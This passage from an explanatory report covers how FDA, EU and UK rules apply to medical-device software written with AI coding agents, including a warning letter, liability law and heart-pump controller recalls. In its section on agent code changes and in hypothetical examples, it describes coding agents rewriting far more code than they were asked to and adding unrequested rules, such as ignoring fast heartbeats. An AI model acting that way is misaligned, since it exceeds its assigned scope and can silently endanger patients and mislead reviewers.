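The last answer is based on an example in the guidance. A programmer uses a debugger, a tool for stepping through code, while writing a quality system, and removes it completely before the system goes live. The FDA does not count the debugger as part of the quality system, though it still recommends some check that the tool works. A coding agent also never runs inside the finished system, but the code it writes stays there, so the FDA could reasonably treat the two differently. The guidance's four long examples are systems for nonconforming products, staff training, business data and product records, not coding assistants.

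In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI. It covers the information these devices give patients or doctors and does not address who or what wrote the code.

### A warning about unreviewed AI output

The FDA has objected at least once to a company that accepted a model's work without review. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. Inspectors found that it had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing its products. The firm replied that it did not know validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

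In a warning letter, the FDA told a drug manufacturer that if it resumed production, an authorized person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI.

The letter concerned drugs and documents, so it sets no rule for device code. AI was only one of the firm's problems. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. Even so, device makers must also have someone review and approve their quality documents, so a company that let an agent write its risk file and filed it without reading it would be open to the same criticism. The firm's reply also describes a familiar failure, in which the model left out a requirement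 and nobody at the firm knew enough to notice.

### Whether to wrap a prototype or start again

Innolitics and its critics disagree about how a company can turn a program that clinicians built by prompting an AI into a cleared device. For its hypothetical heart-failure detector, Innolitics would first work with the cardiologists to write down what data the program should accept, what it should report, and how accurate and fast it must be. It would then list the hazards, such as a corrupted recording or a false alarm, and choose a control for each. Next it would build a wrapper that rejects bad data, handles crashes and checks that results are within expected limits. It would also replace insecure libraries and merge duplicated code. Finally, it would test everything and link each requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

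Innolitics holds that compliance depends on the evidence, not on the code. It points out that people expected the FDA to refuse programs that had no screen, were kits for other developers, or were developed in two-week cycles, but the agency has cleared devices of all three kinds.

These precedents help Innolitics' case less than it suggests. They show that the FDA accepts new kinds of product and new ways of organizing work. But for one of them, AISight, PathAI held design reviews as the work went along, and Innolitics' critics say a prototype built by prompting lacks a record of such reviews.

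Innolitics acknowledges that many regulatory consultants think such a prototype is too opaque, relies on too many unchecked components, and is too detached from written requirements. StarFish Medical advises throwing away code that nobody understands for a similar reason. The consultants' best argument is that if nobody recorded the design intent (the reason the program does each thing) at the time, the company can only guess at it later.

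Suppose the detector ignores any heartbeat faster than 150 a minute because the model treated very fast beats as noise, though nobody asked for this. If the company works out the requirements by reading the code, "ignore beats above 150" becomes a requirement with its own passing test. A patient with heart failure whose heart beats at 160 then gets no warning, and the wrapper's output check doesn't help because "no sign of heart failure" is a valid result. If the cardiologists write the requirements without looking at the code, they will probably require fast beats to count, and the code will fail that test.

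The rules don't fully support either side. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules for devices have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires a design plan, written requirements, reviews, testing and records of changes. But when the FDA introduced its design rules in 1996, it exempted early concept and feasibility work. So a clinician's prototype doesn't need a documented history, and the consultants are wrong if they mean that its origin disqualifies it.

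But if the company puts the prototype's code into the product and the detector is in class C, IEC 62304 requires a detailed design for every unit, including those inside the wrapper. The standard lets companies assemble missing evidence afterwards for "legacy software", but only for products already legally on sale, so a new detector doesn't qualify. The FDA also holds that testing alone is often not enough, and wants companies to prevent defects during development. Compliance does depend on the evidence, as Innolitics says, but for high-risk software that evidence has to cover the inside of the prototype as well as its inputs and outputs.

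Wrapping was attractive mainly because rewriting was slow. Innolitics estimates that starting again would delay a product by a year or more. Coding agents have weakened that argument, because an agent that can build a prototype in days can also build a second version from the finished specification. The company could give the specification to a fresh session that has never seen the prototype, then run both programs on the same recordings. Where the results differed, the cardiologists would decide which was right and record why. The first recording of a racing heart would reveal the rule about 150 beats, unless the second session had made the same assumption. Nobody appears to have tested whether wrapped prototypes fail more often than rewritten ones.

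### Software that hospitals write for themselves

In the EU, an independent organization called a notified body has to check the technical file for most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in software development, including risk management and testing, and has no separate rule for AI-written code. Britain has its own regulator but still accepts most devices that carry the EU's CE mark.

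These systems were designed for companies that sell devices. But suppose a hospital physicist prompts an AI to write a program that measures the density of kidney masses, and the hospital's radiologists start using it.

US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative programs and some programs that give doctors advice whose basis they can check. Programs that analyse medical images are not excluded, so the physicist's program is a device. The FDA exempts licensed practitioners from registering if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. This exemption fits a doctor who writes a tool for her own patients, but it is less clear that it fits a hospital that gives the tool to forty radiologists.

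EU law has a conditional exemption for health institutions. The hospital must work under a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, and review what happens in clinical use. It may not pass the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. The regulation's general safety requirements still apply. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The density program would probably fail this test, because ordinary image viewers already measure density. The exemption would also no longer cover the program if the physicist emailed a copy to a separate hospital.

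In Great Britain, the device regulations mainly apply to products that someone places on the market, so software that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients has generally fallen outside them. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. The Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), the professional body for hospital physicists and engineers, advises hospitals to manage their own software much as a manufacturer would, with a quality system, a risk file and technical records.

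The NHS in England also has two clinical-safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the system's maker and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys it, so a hospital that writes its own software must meet both. Each requires a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, a hazard log, and a written case that the system is safe enough to use.

The NHS standards apply whether or not the software counts as a medical device. They would probably cover the Cataract Calendar, the eyedrop schedule that began at a hackathon, if an NHS hospital gave it to patients. Neither standard requires anyone to read the code. A clinician could still catch many errors through the hazard log, since "the schedule shows the wrong eye" is an obvious entry to anyone who treats cataracts, though an intercept that differs between scanners is less obvious.

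### Who is liable for a defect

A new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a "product" under the old directive from 1985. The new one includes software, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or as an online service.

If a viewer showed the woman's kidney tumour as a harmless cyst and her treatment came too late, then to get compensation under the directive, she would have to prove that the viewer was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. She wouldn't have to prove that the company had been negligent, so it wouldn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line of code.

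The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect in complicated software. If the woman's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test reports and the logs of its coding agent. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the viewer was defective. The same presumption applies if the viewer did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but that will be hard if it kept few records of how the agent wrote the code.

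A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though countries may choose not to allow this defence. A company could hardly use it for the density error, because a scan of a water-filled phantom would have exposed the mistake, and the fact that nobody had read the code would not excuse the company.

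Makers of physical goods can usually escape liability if the defect arose after the product left their control. Under the new directive, software makers stay liable for the updates they control, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which appears to cover PowerPack, the add-on for the Loop insulin app. But if a company builds a free library into a viewer it sells, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the library, is liable for the library's defects. The directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital may be liable for software it writes itself, although courts will probably have to decide whether a public hospital's use counts as commercial activity.

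The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act of 1987 leaves it unclear whether software supplied without a physical medium is a product.

### Releasing a version in stages

A staged release, like the 1% pilot described earlier, limits harm only if each stage lasts long enough for reports to come in, and common schedules are much too short. Apple's standard option for iPhone apps sends automatic updates to 1% of users on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next six days. In the earlier image viewer example, about 60 people come to harm before the third report. On Apple's schedule, that report would arrive on the sixth day, when half the users would already have the defect.

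Who the first users are matters as well as how many there are. Ten hospitals with the same model of scanner might never open an Enhanced Multi-frame file, the format that exposed the fault in the True 3D Viewer. A company would learn more from ten hospitals that differ in their scanners, languages and time zones.

A release also needs a tested way to return to the old version. Suppose version 2 of an insulin app stores doses in hundredths of a unit, so that 1.5 units becomes 150. If the company finds a fault and returns everyone to version 1, the old program may read the stored 150 as 150 units. A coding agent that changes a storage format to make a feature easier to build could create this problem without changing anything the user sees. Testers should install the new version, use it, go back to the old one and check the stored data.

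### When an agent changes the code

After clearance, a company decides for itself whether a software change needs a new submission, and records its reasons. A change generally needs new clearance if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, but not if it only brings the device back to its cleared specification.

Coding agents make this decision harder because they often change more than anyone asked. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct a viewer's ultrasound ruler, which should take six lines, and the agent rewrites the whole 600-line measuring module. The requested fix only restores the specification, but the new code also measures CT scans. The company should therefore judge the change by comparing the old and new code, since the request describes only a small part of it. Innolitics suggests including limits on code length and complexity in the specification,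 which would at least make the 600-line rewrite stand out.

The company can also run both versions on old cases and compare every length. Suppose it has 10,000 stored studies, of which 600 are ultrasound. Only ultrasound lengths should differ, so if 35 CT lengths have changed too, the agent altered something that nobody requested. At two seconds a study, both runs together take about 11 hours. The comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer for any study, but it can't detect errors that both versions share.

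US law also lets a company ask the FDA to authorize planned changes in advance. The plan has to describe the changes and how the company will test them, so it could cover a retrained model or support for a new scanner, but not unspecified changes that an AI agent writes later. According to Innolitics, GE HealthCare releases new versions of its Critical Care Suite under such a plan and retests each one against the same intended use.

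Companies that change software without the FDA's agreement can face action from the agency. MedTech Dive reports that in September 2023 the FDA sent a warning letter to the heart-pump maker Abiomed, partly because the company had not sought approval for software that worked with its pump.

### Reporting incidents

When US manufacturers learn that their device may have caused a death or serious injury, they must report it within 30 days, or within five working days if they need to act quickly to protect the public. They must also report a malfunction that could cause such harm if it happened again. In the EU, the limit is 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. British rules have been similar since June 2025.

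American hospitals have a narrower duty, to report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. If a radiologist notices that a viewer's ruler is wrong and measures the mass some other way, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The manufacturer may never get the most useful kind of report, one that arrives before the defect has hurt a patient. It can partly make up for this by putting a "report a problem" button next to the ruler that sends the software version and image type with each complaint.

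Incident reports, like recall records, do not have to include how the code was written. A company can keep this information itself by recording which parts of each release an agent wrote, the model it used and the request it was given. If the company then finds that the agent assumed a CT intercept of −1024 in the density tool, it can check everything else the agent wrote for the same assumption. People also repeat their mistakes, but one model may have written code for every product the company sells.

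### Updates that did not reach every unit

A correction can be written without reaching every device, as several 2026 recalls of Abiomed's Impella system show. Impella is a small temporary pump that doctors pass through a blood vessel into a weak heart. A bedside console, the Automated Impella Controller, runs the pump and sounds the alarms. A separate flow of purge fluid keeps blood out of the pump's motor.

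In February 2026 Abiomed wrote to hospitals outside the US about 62 consoles that still ran software versions 8.2.2 to 8.5, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Abiomed Automated Impella Controller (AIC)* (2026), record Z-1591-2026. With one type of pump, the alarm for a blocked purge system could appear late, which the FDA attributes to software design. Abiomed told hospitals to stop using the consoles with that pump until they had version 10.1 or later. To check the version, staff had to read the number in the lower left corner of the screen at start-up. The record gives two different product codes for the pump, 0550-0008 in the reason for the recall and 0550-0007 in the instructions, which could confuse a nurse trying to match a pump to the warning.

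In April, Abiomed began a second recall, this time for missing hardware changes, including a device to hold a cable away from a chip and a retainer for a memory card. Abiomed had been making the changes when consoles came in for service, so consoles that had not come in did not have them. Most consoles were already up to date, according to Cardiovascular Business' *J&J recalls certain heart pump controllers due to hardware issues*, but 91 were not. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Abiomed Automated Impella Controller (AIC)* (2026), record Z-2211-2026, lists them in 14 US states and nine other countries. Any of the four faults could stop a console from starting or suddenly interrupt support for the heart, according to the FDA's *Heart Pump Correction*. The FDA still let hospitals use the consoles while they waited, because a patient without a pump may be worse off. Abiomed had reported no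 serious injuries or deaths from these faults by 14 April.

In September, the FDA also published an alert about consoles that needed hardware, firmware or software updates. Abiomed had again found them by reviewing its servicing records. The faults included a console that might not recognize the cassette that supplies the purge fluid, an unreliable button and failures at start-up, according to *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026). Abiomed had reported no serious injuries or deaths by 8 September. Recall Atlas' *Automated Impella Controller recall (Abiomed, Nov 2026)* (2026), a copy of the FDA's data, lists this recall in Class I. It also lists a separate Class II recall from 30 September for faults that Abiomed had corrected with firmware and software patches in 2019, including one that affected the accuracy of a pressure signal. Using that recall's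 date to work out when the faults occurred would give an answer about seven years too late.

Another recall, described in the FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction*, concerned a software error that could make any of the consoles restart. Abiomed issued new instructions while it worked on a correction. By 27 April 2026 the company had reported two serious injuries and one death. Hospitals could not avoid the error by installing the latest software version, which also had it.

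Consoles that receive updates only during service will fall further behind if coding agents speed up releases. Suppose a company services each console once a year and releases a new version every month. Twelve versions will be in use at once, and with three pump models there will be 36 combinations to test, compared with 6 if the company releases twice a year. The delayed purge alarm occurred in a combination of old software and one type of pump.

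Sending updates over the hospital network would shorten the delay, but it would also deliver any new defect to every console at once, and a hospital can't update a console that is keeping a patient alive. The company therefore needs to list every serial number with its current version and follow up on units that have not reported in. Abiomed found its outdated consoles by searching old servicing records, which suggests it had no such list or did not check it.

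A console could also warn the staff if its software is older than a newly connected pump requires. The manufacturer has to build this check into the first version it sells, because the consoles that miss updates run the oldest software.
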